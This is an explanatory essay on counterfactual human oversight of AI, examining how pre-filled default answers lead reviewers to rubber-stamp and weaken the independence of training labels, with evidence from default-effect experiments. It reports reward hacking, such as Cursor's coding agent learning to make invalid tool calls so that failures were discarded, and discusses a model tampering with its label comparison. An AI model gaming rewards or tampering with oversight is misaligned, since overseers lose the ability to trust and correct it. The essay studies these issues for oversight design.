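# Default answers and rubber-stamping in counterfactual human oversight

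## Oversight by sampled human judgment, and where defaults enter

Counterfactual oversight is a way of supervising an AI system that makes more decisions than people can check. For each decision, the system predicts what a human would say if asked, and acts on that prediction. People answer in a small random sample of cases, and the system learns from their answers to predict later ones. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the scheme in his blog post *Human in counterfactual loop*. It is one form of human-anchored AI, the class of systems for which actual or predicted human judgments define the intended behaviour.

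The scheme depends on reviewers judging the sampled cases, and ordinary review software can undermine that. The system has already predicted the answer by the time a person looks at a case, so the interface can show the prediction with a button to confirm it. An answer that is already filled in and stands unless the reviewer changes it is a default, and approving it without judging it is rubber-stamping. In the training signal (the labels, ratings or approvals that update a model), a rubber-stamped approval is indistinguishable from a considered one.

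### The coin and the prediction

People usually distinguish three levels of human supervision. A fully autonomous system runs without any. With a human in the loop, the system does what a person tells it to do. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth, a human in the *counterfactual* loop.

When the system needs human feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, 0.001% in his example. It gives a human the relevant context and collects an answer only if the coin comes up heads. In both cases, it predicts the answer the human would eventually give if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction as though the human had been present and given that answer. When a human is consulted, the real answer can therefore arrive hours or days later, as training data.

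As long as the system cannot foresee the coin flip, answering the counterfactual question only requires predicting what the human will say if the coin lands heads. Every case in which the human is consulted tests a prediction of this form.

The scheme lets machines act without waiting for a person's judgment, so one person can oversee many machines and spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. The "human" could be a committee or, in Christiano's extreme example, a whole democracy. The scheme also helps when the goal is hard to write down. A rule such as "buy any asset whose expected price is higher tomorrow" gives the wrong answer if the asset is about to be frozen, or if the purchase is legally or ethically dubious. A system that predicts human answers can account for such conditions without anyone having listed them.

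At a consultation rate of 0.001%, a million decisions produce about ten consultations (1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10), and each reply represents about 100,000 decisions that no human sees. Rare kinds of case mostly go unseen. If 1% of the decisions, or 10,000, raise some special legal question, the expected number of consultations on them is 0.1, and the chance of having none is about 90%. If the reviewer approves three of the ten consulted cases without reading them, only seven judgments represent the whole million, at about 143,000 decisions each, and nobody can tell from the ten records which seven they are.

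Christiano gives two reasons for keeping the probability of consulting a person above zero. The first is to collect training data. A sophisticated predictor could get by with very few direct observations by drawing on other knowledge. For example, someone who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" can guess the speaker's view of a plan that involves dropping them. A weak predictor may need to consult people regularly, though many similar systems can share the answers. The second reason is to keep the overseer in practice, since a person who steps in very rarely may forget how to do the job. He regards this as a very weak requirement because it applies to the person and not to each machine, so one person reviewing a few decisions a day could cover a warehouse of thousands of machines. Rubber-stamping defeats both purposes, because the reply adds no information about what the person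 thinks and the person gets no practice.

Christiano named two unsolved problems in *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a project summary published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research. The system must not do harm by predicting the operator wrongly, and the operator must be able to give meaningful oversight in domains too complex to reason about unaided. The second problem matters here because the most obvious aid for a struggling reviewer is the system's own answer.

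### Why the sample has to be random

Described without the coin, counterfactual oversight is close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, as Christiano notes in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Supervised systems commonly fail when the world drifts away from the training data, or when the data contain a coincidental pattern that does not hold in use. The usual remedies are to keep collecting data after deployment and to make the training cases as similar as possible to the real ones. Counterfactual oversight takes both remedies to the limit, because any case may become a training case and the draw happens after the system has made its decision. If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot treat training cases differently from the rest, so a system that behaves well on training cases must behave well on the others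 too. Christiano thinks this is overkill for most purposes and would be surprised if researchers ever really needed a cryptographic random number generator for it. He values it as a check that there is a robust solution that takes fairly few resources.

An episode at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, shows what can happen when a system influences which cases count. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the team at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid call to one of its tools. Training then pushed the agent towards making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. The team fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as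 failures.

Random selection determines which cases get labels, but not how reviewers produce them. If every reviewer sees the predicted answer before replying, a random draw yields a representative sample of what people say *after seeing the predicted answer*. The conditional question then changes from "given heads, what will the human say?" to "given heads, and given that the human is looking at my answer, what will the human say?", which is much easier to answer when the reviewer is in a hurry.

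### Labels without the system's influence

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, connected Christiano's scheme with Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering AI that learns only from episodes in which nobody sees its answer. Dai argued that, in machine learning terms, both are supervised training that continues throughout deployment on randomly selected episodes. Dai also stated the missing condition, usually taken for granted in supervised training, that whoever produces the label must do so without causal influence from the system. The system's output should stay in protected storage until a simple automated procedure compares it with the label. The labeller may look at the question and any other input the system had.

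This guards against self-confirming predictions, which come true because someone made them. A commenter on Dai's post recalled the standard example, in which an oracle that everyone trusts predicts that a company's shares will fall steeply by the end of the day. Shareholders sell, and the price falls. The prediction counts as accurate even if the price would have held without it.

The same structure appears in human review. A reviewer who sees the prediction *x* for a case gives the answer *a*(*x*), and the prediction is self-confirming when *a*(*x*) = *x*. Under Dai's condition, *a*(*x*) does not depend on *x*, so the system is right only if it predicts the answer the reviewer would have given anyway. If a reviewer accepts every prediction, *a*(*x*) = *x* for every *x*, and the system is right whatever it predicts. Most reviewers presumably fall between these extremes. A reviewer's *following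 rate* is the share of cases in which they take the default whatever it is.

An independent label is a human answer given without any influence from the system's own answer. Ideally the definition would also exclude other sources of influence and shared bias. The commenter who recalled the share-price example also pointed out that hiding one oracle's output does not hide the outputs of other people's oracles, so several systems could end up learning from one another. *JABER* (2026), a proposal for quality control in data labelling, similarly warns that people and language models that share a bias will agree with each other, and that a system that counts their votes as separate evidence will become overconfident in a wrong label. A reviewer can therefore meet Dai's condition and still provide less evidence than a fully independent vote would.

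In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano compares two ways of training a system to answer questions. People can write example answers, which many systems can share, but this gives no credit to good answers that differ from the human one. Or people can score the system's own answers, which suits the task better but takes more human effort, because the scores apply to only one system and become outdated as it changes. The independence condition is slightly different for ratings, because the rater has to see the answer. Only the score must stay independent, so a rating screen can show the answer and leave the score blank. A score already filled in would be a default like any other. The rater may still be misled by a fluent but wrong answer, which is a problem with ratings in general.

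Dai later changed his mind about part of the post. He had written that independent labels and a secure comparison would rule out self-confirming predictions and reward hacking (scoring well by gaming the measurement). Alex Turner objected that the comparison runs on a physical machine, which a capable enough system might tamper with. Christiano replied that the standard training method does not optimise for tampering, and that the worry belongs under inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model really pursues the objective used to train it. Dai came to think that the model would have to behave as if it had no influence on the label even when it does, which struck him as a rather unnatural kind of agent. The exchange concerns systems powerful enough to break out of containment, but a pre-filled form violates the same condition without any tampering, because the designer shows the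 reviewer the system's answer.

### Three screens for one case

In the trading example, the system proposes to buy shares in a shipping company and predicts that the human would answer "buy". The case file includes a note, some way down, that a regulator may suspend trading in the shares. The coin comes up heads, and a reviewer opens the case on one of three screens.

| Screen | What the reviewer sees | Least effort that closes the case | Default? | Independent label? |
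|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank field | The file and an empty answer field | Typing any answer | No | Yes |
| Suggestion beside a blank field | The file, the words "Suggested answer: buy", and an empty field | Copying one word | No | No |
| Pre-filled field | The file, a field that already contains "buy", and an accept button | One click | Yes | No |

All three screens can leave the same entry in the training data, which pairs this case with the answer "buy". The difference between them is lost unless someone also logs which screen the reviewer used.

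A tired reviewer can still fill a blank field with "buy" without thinking, because most proposals turn out fine. But that answer does not depend on the system's prediction. If the system had predicted "refuse", the same reviewer would still have typed "buy", and someone could have investigated the mismatch.

A reviewer who is shown the suggestion still has to produce an answer, and may well read the whole file. But the reviewer now starts from "buy", and the note about the regulator has to outweigh that suggestion. Showing a suggestion can also help. If the system had predicted "refuse" because of the regulator, the suggestion might have led the reviewer to a line they would otherwise have skipped, and the final answer would have been better. A suggestion can therefore make a label more accurate even though the label is no longer independent of the system's prediction.

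The pre-filled field also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A reviewer can agree with one click, but to disagree they must clear the field, type another answer, and in many workflows explain why. A reviewer who agreed after studying the file leaves the same record as one who agreed without reading it.

Pre-filling the answer also weakens an advantage that Christiano claimed for the scheme. He argued that, with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the human overseer would also have made. Suppose the shares freeze a week after the purchase. The reviewer's answer helps to distinguish these two causes if the field was blank. But if the field was pre-filled, the log contains a prediction of "buy" and a matching human answer, so the failure looks like human error even if the reviewer would have refused without seeing a suggested answer.

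Designers pre-fill fields to save time, but the saving is small in the scheme as Christiano described it. If each review takes an hour, ten consultations in a million decisions take ten hours. A button that cut each review to a minute would save nearly all of that time, but it would make all ten labels doubtful. The pressure to pre-fill grows with the consultation rate. If a weak predictor needs a human answer in one case out of fifty, the same million decisions require 20,000 consultations, and the button saves nearly 20,000 hours. Rates of that order are closer to what people use in practice.

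### Present-day relatives

A measurement system at Meta handles labels much as Christiano's proposal does. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how the company evaluates chat agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. A language model judges the conversations, and a human reviewer labels a sample of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the two agree, the label stands; otherwise an escalation reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides. People can therefore use the judge's answer only after someone has committed to an independent label. The main difference from Christiano's proposal is that the verdicts are used to measure the agent, not to steer its individual decisions.

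The Meta figures also show the value of an outside reference. One panel of judges had been in production for over a year before anyone checked it against audited labels from live traffic. Every component metric had looked acceptable, but on failures of the agent's own ability, the panel's net detection rate (the share of real failures it caught minus the share of sound conversations it wrongly flagged) was −0.022, about what guessing would give. However, combining human and machine judgment seems to have helped. For one agent, the combined workflow judged task completion with 82.1% accuracy, against 75.6% for the judge alone and 67.9% for humans alone, though Luo and Gao had no confidence intervals for the comparison.

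Research on sparse expert feedback also tries to make do with few human judgments. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models on tasks with no mechanical check, such as writing short stories. During training, a reward model scores outputs in the expert's place. When its scores stop tracking the expert's, training pauses, the expert grades a fresh batch, and those grades are used to update the reward model. For the small model Qwen3-8B, updating the reward model's instructions recovered up to 35% of the achievable improvement with about a fiftieth of the expert grades that direct supervision used. Retraining the reward model on the expert's written assessments recovered around 80% with as little as a twentieth of the grades.

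The reward model corresponds to Christiano's predictor, and by default Ye and Benton chose the samples at random. They also tried picking the cases on which the reward model was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert, and found no benefit. The setup differs considerably from counterfactual oversight because feedback comes in rounds during training, with no coin flip for each deployed decision, and the "expert" is a stronger language model standing in for a person. A reward model that learned only from the expert's numerical scores broke down much sooner under further training than one that learned from the full written assessments. This result bears on defaults because a click on "accept" conveys less information than a score.

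Other current work keeps only the sampling or only the training. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that a language model rate every case and humans rate a subsample, only to estimate how good a system is. Because the evaluators decide which cases get a human rating, they know each case's chance of selection and can correct for it, even when the model's ratings are poor predictors of the human ones. They can therefore direct more human effort to cases where the model predicts badly, without biasing the estimate. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, train a second model to decide which of the first model's answers to check more closely. This concentrates effort on suspect answers, but the checked answers are then not representative of the rest.

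Something like the accept button appears most clearly in the review of machine-written labels. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents follow the policies they are given, the language model Sonnet 5 proposes the test labels, and one person checks each label and discards the cases that fail. The paper acknowledges that this check does not show the labels to be independent of Sonnet 5. For a separate comparison, a reviewer judged 100 sampled episodes without seeing the existing labels.

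The extreme case is a product whose model is deliberately rewarded when users accept its output. Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, which is better than showing nothing only when *p* exceeds 25%. This is reasonable for Cursor, since suggestions that programmers accept are more or less what the company is trying to produce. In oversight, however, acceptance has to express the overseer's opinion about the case. Tab's suggestions are also not defaults in the strict sense, because a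 programmer who ignores one and keeps typing has rejected it.

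## What an accepted default reveals about judgment

A reviewer who reads every case and one who has stopped reading could both approve 97% of cases, about the rate some deployment records show for coding agents. A small model of yes/no review shows why.

### Two ways to reach 97% approval

In a simple model, a reviewer decides yes-or-no cases, each with an answer already filled in. The reviewer follows this default in a share *f* of cases (the following rate) and decides the rest without regard to it. The default is wrong at rate *d*, and the reviewer's own judgment is wrong at rate *h*.

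This is an illustration, not a description of measured behaviour. It assumes that reviewers are no more likely to follow the default on easy cases than on hard ones, and that a case that fools the system is no more likely than any other to fool the reviewer. Both assumptions are presumably false for real reviewers.

A reviewer who judges can agree with the default in two ways. Both may be right, with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*), or both may be wrong, with probability *dh*, because with only two possible answers two wrong answers must match. Adding the cases in which the reviewer simply follows gives:

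approval rate = *f* + (1 − *f*)[(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*) + *dh*]

Now compare two review teams. One mostly follows a mediocre system, and the other judges every answer of a very good one.

| | Mostly following | Always judging |
|---|---|---|
| Following rate (*f*) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Default wrong (*d*) | 10% | 2% |
| Judgment wrong (*h*) | 5% | 1% |
| **Approval rate** | **97.2%** | **97.0%** |
| Wrong defaults approved, per 1,000 cases | 81 | 0.2 |
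| Wrong defaults rejected, per 1,000 cases | 19 | 19.8 |
| Right defaults rejected, per 1,000 cases | 9 | 9.8 |

So an approval rate alone cannot show whether anyone judged, and neither can the rejections. A manager who checked the first team's rejected defaults would find that about two thirds of the rejections were justified (19 of 28), and the second team's rejections would look the same (19.8 of 29.6). The teams differ only in their approvals. One in twelve of the first team's approved answers is wrong, against about one in 5,000 of the second team's. To discover this, someone has to work out the right answer for a sample of approved cases, and nobody does that routinely because an approved case looks finished.

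The formula does set a minimum for the share of cases judged. Reviewers reject a default only when they judge the case and disagree, so the rejection rate equals (1 − *f*) times the rate of disagreement among judged cases. Because the rate of disagreement cannot exceed 1, a team that rejects 3% of defaults must have judged at least 3% of cases. The approval rate supports no stronger claim, since a 3% rejection rate fits both a team that judges every case and disagrees with 3% of the defaults and a team that judges a fifth of its cases and disagrees with 15% of those.

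### Randomising the default

Researchers can measure *f* by randomizing the default. Half the reviewers (or half the cases) get "yes" as the pre-filled answer and the other half get "no". Let *p* be the share of yes answers among reviewers who judge. With "yes" filled in, the overall share of yes answers is *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. With "no" filled in, it is (1 − *f*)*p*. The difference is *f*, so measuring it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

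Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein of Columbia University published an experiment of this form in 2003. They asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group was asked to imagine that they had just moved to a state where residents are not donors unless they sign up, and could confirm or change that status. A second group got the same question with the default reversed, and a third had to choose with no default. Donating was chosen by 82% of people when it was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default.

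Therefore, 40% of people (82 − 42) followed whichever default they were given, and the other 60% would have given the same answer under either. In the model, *f* is 0.4 and surviving judgment is 0.6. Of that 60%, 70% (42 out of 60) chose to donate. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can explain little of the gap.

The estimate is rough. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 54 people, and the 40-point difference has a margin of error of about ±17 points. The estimate also compares shares of people who each answered once, whereas a reviewer's following rate is the share of cases in which that reviewer accepts the default. The question was also about a preference, which many respondents may not have formed beforehand. A reviewer checking whether a contract has a termination clause can look up the answer and may be harder to sway.

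Comparing a pre-filled form with a blank one can hide how many people follow defaults. Without a default, 79% agreed to donate, only 3 points below the 82% who did when donating was the default, and the difference was not significant. A designer who compared only those two forms might conclude that pre-filling hardly matters. If the 79% reflects what people think when they have to choose, about nine in ten of the followers would have agreed to donate anyway ((79 − 42) ÷ 40 = 92.5%), and the default changed only the few remaining answers. Comparing the two forms measures only how many answers the default changed. Finding how many *would have* changed had the default been different requires testing two opposite defaults, and that number is the one that matters when deciding whether a reply is evidence about the case. The two numbers can differ greatly when defaults are mostly right. For the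 first team in the table, switching from a pre-filled form to a blank one would lower agreement with the system by about 11 points, although the reviewers follow the default in 80% of cases.

All of this assumes that nobody rejects a default *because* it is the default. Suppose instead that 45% of people follow the default and 5% defy it, always choosing the opposite. The measured difference is still 40 points, because the defiers cancel some of the followers. This implies that 60% of answers are independent of the default, when only 50% are. Each percentage point of defiance inflates the estimate of independent answers by two points. A suspicious reviewer, or one who rejects something now and then to look diligent, could produce this error. The error seems unlikely to be large in routine work, where disagreeing usually takes longer than accepting.

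### What the unaffected answers can stand for

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, put this kind of inference on a formal footing. Economists normally infer what people prefer from what they choose, and that breaks down when the same people would choose differently under another default. Goldin and Reck's method rests on four assumptions:

- People's real preferences do not depend on which option is the default.
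- The default each person faces is unrelated to their preferences and habits, as random assignment guarantees.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under either default prefers that option.
- Defaults only ever pull people towards themselves, so there are no defiers.

Usually each person decides once, under one default, so nobody can observe what they would have chosen under the other. The no-defiers assumption helps because it implies that anyone who chooses against the default would make the same choice under either one. If Y(1) is the share choosing an option when it is the default and Y(0) is the share choosing it when it is not, then the share of people unaffected by the default is Y(0) + 1 − Y(1). Among them, the share who prefer the option is Y(0) divided by that sum. With the organ-donation figures, these formulas give the 60% and the 70%.

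Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American firm that switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. 49.1% of new employees enrolled under opt-in, and 85.9% enrolled under opt-out. So the default made no difference to 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of that group preferred to enrol. If some employees were defiers, the 77.7% is a lower bound, because defiers add equally to the share who enrolled under opt-in and the share who opted out under opt-out, which moves the estimate towards one half.

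The preferences of the other 36.8%, who followed the default, are harder to determine. Without further assumptions, the share of all employees who preferred enrolment could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%. Without the no-defiers assumption either, we can conclude only that it was at least 35%. Goldin and Reck estimated the followers' preferences under several assumptions. If followers were like everyone else, 77.7% of them wanted to enrol. If they resembled unaffected colleagues of the same age, sex, race and pay, about 71% did. If people follow defaults mainly when little is at stake for them, the estimate falls to 56%. The first assumption looks doubtful, since groups of employees with more unaffected members also showed a stronger preference for enrolling.

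The cases a reviewer actually judges are probably not representative of the rest. People look closely at the file that seems odd, or the first one after lunch. If a reviewer judged only 20% of the cases, those are the ones that attracted attention, and the other 80% may differ in the very ways that made it easy to accept the default without scrutiny.

Goldin and Reck propose a tool that could help with this, which is to change something, such as time pressure, that affects how susceptible people are to a default but not what they prefer. In their invented example about online privacy, 75% of customers choose independently of the default under ordinary conditions, and 95% do under better ones. The proportion of all customers who choose independently and want to share their data rises from 40% to 45%. So a quarter of the 20% who started choosing for themselves want to share their data, compared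 with 53% of those who already chose for themselves. In a review queue, an experimenter could randomise both the default and the time allowed per case, and learn how reviewers judge the cases they would otherwise have let pass.

The assumption about people unaffected by the default fits review less well than it fits pensions. The calculation also counts as surviving judgment the answers of a reviewer who types "yes" every time without opening the file, and those of a reviewer who is fooled by a misleading file. Surviving judgment measured this way is an upper limit on the share of cases that anyone thought about, and it does not measure how good the thinking was.

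Counterfactual oversight suits the randomised test in one respect, because showing a reviewer the opposite of the prediction does not change what the system does. But it can still make the label wrong, and showing the two defaults equally often does not correct the average. In the donation experiment, the even mix pulls the share in favour towards one half, giving 62% where the answers unaffected by the default give 70%. Goldin and Reck note the same effect for a referendum whose wording varies at random.

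If the true following rate is 0.8 and a judging reviewer answers yes 90% of the time, estimating *f* to within 5 points takes a little over 500 consulted cases, half of them with each default. At Christiano's consultation rate of 0.001%, that requires some 50 million decisions. Flipping half the defaults would also teach reviewers to distrust them, because a flipped default is usually wrong, much like a planted error. The experiment would then measure how people treat a useless system. Flipping one default in ten disturbs reviewers less but raises the requirement to about 2,300 cases.

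### Why better defaults get less attention

The last difficulty arises because a person's *f* depends on how good the defaults are, or at least on how good the person believes them to be. *Defaults and Attention* (Caplin and Martin, 2012) treats attention as an effort that people choose whether to make. In its example, a person chooses between two options, one of which is better for them. A randomly set default suits half of all people, and a well-chosen one suits two thirds. Effort brings one or two clues, each correct three times in four. The clues raise the chance of choosing the better option from 50% to 75% with the random default, and from 67% to 78% with the well-chosen one.

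Effort therefore raises the rate of good choices by 25 percentage points when the default is random and by 11 when the default is better. Some people will make the effort for 25 points but not for 11. They choose well up to 75% of the time with the random default, because they pay attention, but 67% of the time with the better one, because they stop looking, so improving the default makes their decisions worse. People who would look in both cases, or in neither, do better with the better default. The overall effect therefore depends on how many people look only when the default is random.

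Caplin and Martin tested this on 53 students at New York University, who completed 1,908 rounds in total. Each round offered three options, each a sum of twenty numbers written out in words, with the first option already selected. In rounds picked for payment, students earned $8 for finding the largest sum and $4 otherwise. They knew in advance whether the default had a 33%, 40% or 50% chance of being the best option. Caplin and Martin counted a round as inattentive if it took eight seconds or less, since choices made that fast did no better than the default.

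| Chance that the default is best | Inattentive rounds | Default taken when inattentive | Default taken when attentive | Best option found, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 31% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 83% | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 49% | 95% | 51% | 58% |

As the default improved, inattention rose by more than half, but overall accuracy barely changed, and none of the differences in it were statistically significant. Attentive students accepted the default about as often as it was the best option, while inattentive students accepted the best of the three defaults nearly every time. If the share of inattentive rounds had stayed at 31%, students with the 50% default would have found the best option about 61% of the time, based on the accuracy figures for attentive and inattentive rounds. This estimate is crude because the students who dropped out may have been the worst at arithmetic.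 Caplin and Martin concluded in the version published in 2017 that dropping out can completely cancel the benefit of a good default.

In a second experiment, with 42 students and no default, 24% of rounds were inattentive, down from 31% with a default that was no better than chance. The model cannot explain this drop, since a random default and no default carry the same information. Having to make a selection seems to help a little. Even without a default, though, students gave thoughtless answers in about a quarter of the rounds, and answers of this kind are counted as judgment when the default is randomised.

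The same incentive can distort an improving AI system's approval record. Suppose retraining halves the system's error rate from 10% to 5%, and reviewers who notice the improvement raise their following rate from 0.5 to 0.8, while their own error rate stays at 5%. In the yes/no model, approval rises from 93% to 98%. Wrong answers that get through fall only from 5.3% of cases to 4.1%, and the share of wrong defaults that reviewers catch drops from 47.5% to 19%. On a dashboard, the higher approval rate looks like a better system under unchanged supervision.

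People do not treat all defaults alike, though. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found in a laboratory experiment that people's tendency to accept a default depends on how closely their interests match those of whoever set it, and on how good their own information is. In a second experiment, people followed defaults more readily than equally informative advice. This is some evidence for treating a pre-filled field separately from a suggestion beside a blank field, even when both contain the same word. *Default as advice* (2021), a survey experiment with 1,076 respondents on Dutch pension choices, reports that preselecting an option raised its share by 19 to 28 percentage points, and still by 11 to 22 points when the preselection carried no implied advice. A reviewer who knows that the system's suggestions are worthless may therefore still accept too many of them.

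### Information that nobody gathers

Someone who accepts a default saves the effort of gathering information, but other people may lose knowledge they could have used. In Carlin, Gervais and Manso (2013), *Libertarian Paternalism, Information Production, and Financial Decision Making*, a planner recommends financial options to people who know that the recommendation contains information. This weakens their incentive to find things out for themselves, which slows the spread of knowledge between people. An earlier draft, *Libertarian Paternalism, Information Sharing, and Financial Decision-Making* (2010), shows that defaults can therefore leave people worse off overall.

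Sampled oversight is an extreme case of this structure, since the reviewer does all the work for a finding that is mainly useful in other cases. Carlin and colleagues also found that a planner that discloses only part of what it knows can give people more reason to gather and share information. A review screen could do something similar by showing which passages of a file the system relied on, but not the answer it reached.

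A default may also lead people to give less weight to the information they receive. Momsen and Schneider (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning, Information Avoidance, and Default Bias*, had about 2,300 people choose online between two ways of donating $100 to charity, and varied both the default and the information available. Default effects were considerably larger when people could avoid the information. Participants also took less account of new information when there was a default, even one they had selected themselves. This doesn't fit the yes/no model well, in which people either follow the default or judge as if it were not there. Some reviewers evidently read the file but look for reasons to agree.

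### Habits formed on good defaults

A long run of good defaults can affect how people treat later, worse ones. NHH's *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), a news article from the Norwegian business school where Thomas de Haan worked, describes an experiment he set up with Jona Linde. Two groups faced difficult choices among six options. For 25 rounds, one group's default was always the best option, while the other's was random. The group with good defaults chose them almost exclusively. Then both groups got random defaults. Members of the first group quickly noticed that something was different, and many abandoned the default, but the group still chose worse than the one that had random defaults throughout.

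de Haan and Linde (2018), in *‘Good Nudge Lullaby’*, conclude that past experience of good defaults makes people more likely to follow later ones, to their cost. De Haan's explanation is that an option becomes more attractive to people who have chosen it before. Mere laziness does not seem to account for it, because in the working paper *Nudge lullaby* (2011) the effect held after controlling for a proxy for effort. The working paper also found the effect for men and not for women, which may be a real difference or may be the kind of split that turns up by chance in a laboratory sample.

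Caplin and Martin looked for the same carry-over and did not find it, but their design made it less likely to appear. Blocks lasted 12 rounds, the best default was right only half the time, and students learned the odds at the start of every block. In de Haan and Linde's experiment, the default had been right 25 times in a row, and people had to notice the change for themselves. A drop in an AI system's quality is more like this second case, because nobody warns the reviewer when the predictor meets a new kind of case or an update makes it worse on an old kind. If the carry-over is real, the following rate is highest just when the predictor starts to fail, because it still reflects the months in which the predictor was good.

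### When disagreeing has a price

The people described so far follow defaults to save effort or out of trust. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) studies a decision-maker with a different motive, for whom a mistake is worse if it went against the algorithm's recommendation. Its running example is a judge deciding on bail. A judge who releases a defendant who then reoffends has made a mistake whatever the algorithm recommended. If it recommended jail, the judge must also answer for having overruled it.

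Here, jailing is the safe action and releasing is the risky one. Let *c*₁ be the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *c*₂ the cost of releasing someone who does. A judge who weighs only these costs releases when the probability of trouble is at most *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). The extra penalty Δ for a mistaken release against a "safe" recommendation lowers that threshold to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ). If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 1 and Δ is 2, the threshold drops from 50% to 25%. A judge who has heard the defendant in court and puts the risk at 40% would release them without the penalty but jails them with it, so the decision no longer reveals the judge's opinion.

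McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the loss with a case in which the judge and the algorithm each see half of the relevant information. Each sees a different number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the defendant causes trouble if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If either kind of mistake counts as a loss of 1, the judge or the algorithm alone is wrong 25% of the time. A judge who hears the algorithm's yes/no recommendation and uses it sensibly is wrong 12.5% of the time. With the penalty of 2 on mistaken releases, the error rate rises to 14.1%. If penalties apply in both directions and are very large, the judge always follows the recommendation, so the judge's own information goes unused and the error rate returns to 25%.

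In this example, the recommendation never does worse than no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings it can do worse, whatever rule the algorithm uses to make recommendations. Without a penalty, a recommendation could not do worse than none, because a judge who interprets it correctly can always disregard it.

They also find that the penalty matters most in hard cases. A judge who knows the answer can overrule the machine without risking the penalty, but one who could easily be wrong either way has a strong reason to accept the machine's answer. Rejections in easy cases are therefore poor evidence of independence in difficult ones, where an overseer's opinion would be most informative. Review workflows often unintentionally create a mild version of the penalty, for instance by sending only the disagreements to a supervisor.

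McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two changes to the algorithm. It can make a recommendation less often if people follow that recommendation too readily. Or it can withhold its recommendation when it is uncertain, which lets the judge use private information in borderline cases and signals that they are borderline. In a consulted case, the system would leave the field blank whenever its confidence is low. This would yield independent labels for those cases, but the system's confident mistakes would still appear as pre-filled answers.

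### When following is the sensible thing to do

A reviewer who follows the default may still be doing a good job. In the yes/no model, the error rate is *d* when the reviewer follows and *h* when the reviewer judges, so judging helps only if *h* is below *d*. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time and the system is wrong 2% of the time, every switch from following to judging makes the answers worse on average. Reviewers who can weigh the default together with their own reading may do better than with either approach alone, as the judge in the bail example does, but they need skill to know when to trust each.

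Even when *h* is lower, judging takes effort. If *L* is the reviewer's loss from a wrong answer and *c* is the effort of judging a case, judging is worthwhile when *L*(*d* − *h*) is greater than *c*. In Caplin and Martin's model, a well-chosen default always leaves people better off once the effort they save is counted, even those whose choices get worse. People may also put the saved effort to good use. *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants worked on two tasks at once. High-quality defaults in one task improved decisions in both, because they released attention. A reviewer with forty files and one afternoon might do well to accept the defaults on the routine ones and spend an hour on the merger.

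But this reasoning considers only whether each case gets the right answer. The careful team in the table has *d* at 2% and *h* at 1%. If a review takes an hour, the team spends a thousand hours on a thousand cases to reduce wrong answers from 20 to 10. Few employers would pay for that, and few reviewers would keep it up. The calculation changes for a consulted case, because the purpose of asking is to learn what a person thinks, and a reviewer who defers to the system, however sensibly, has not supplied that.

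## What a model learns from accepted defaults

When a reviewer defers to the system, their reply still goes into the training data, and the next version of the system learns from it. What that version can learn depends on which question the reply answers.

### Two prediction targets

When the screen shows a default answer, "predict what the human would say" can mean two things. The *unaided target* is what the reviewer would say with a blank field, and the *assisted target* is what the reviewer would say after seeing that default. Dai's condition of independent labels amounts to choosing the unaided target. A pre-filled form collects labels for the assisted target, whatever its designers intended.

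In the shipping shares example, suppose the reviewer would read the note about the regulator and refuse if working alone. "Refuse" is then right under the unaided target, and "buy" is wrong. Under the assisted target, if the reviewer always accepts, whichever answer the screen shows is right. The training error (the average mismatch between predictions and labels) therefore falls to zero for a good system, a bad one or one that answers at random. Training changes a model in whatever direction lowers this error. Since no direction does so here, the labels cannot teach the system to prefer one answer to another.

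Accepted defaults can still make a model more confident. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" whenever its estimated probability exceeds 50%. It estimates 51% on a case where the truth is "no". If its "yes" becomes the label, the next update pushes the estimate towards 100%. A rule that leaves the field blank when confidence is low would then no longer catch the error.

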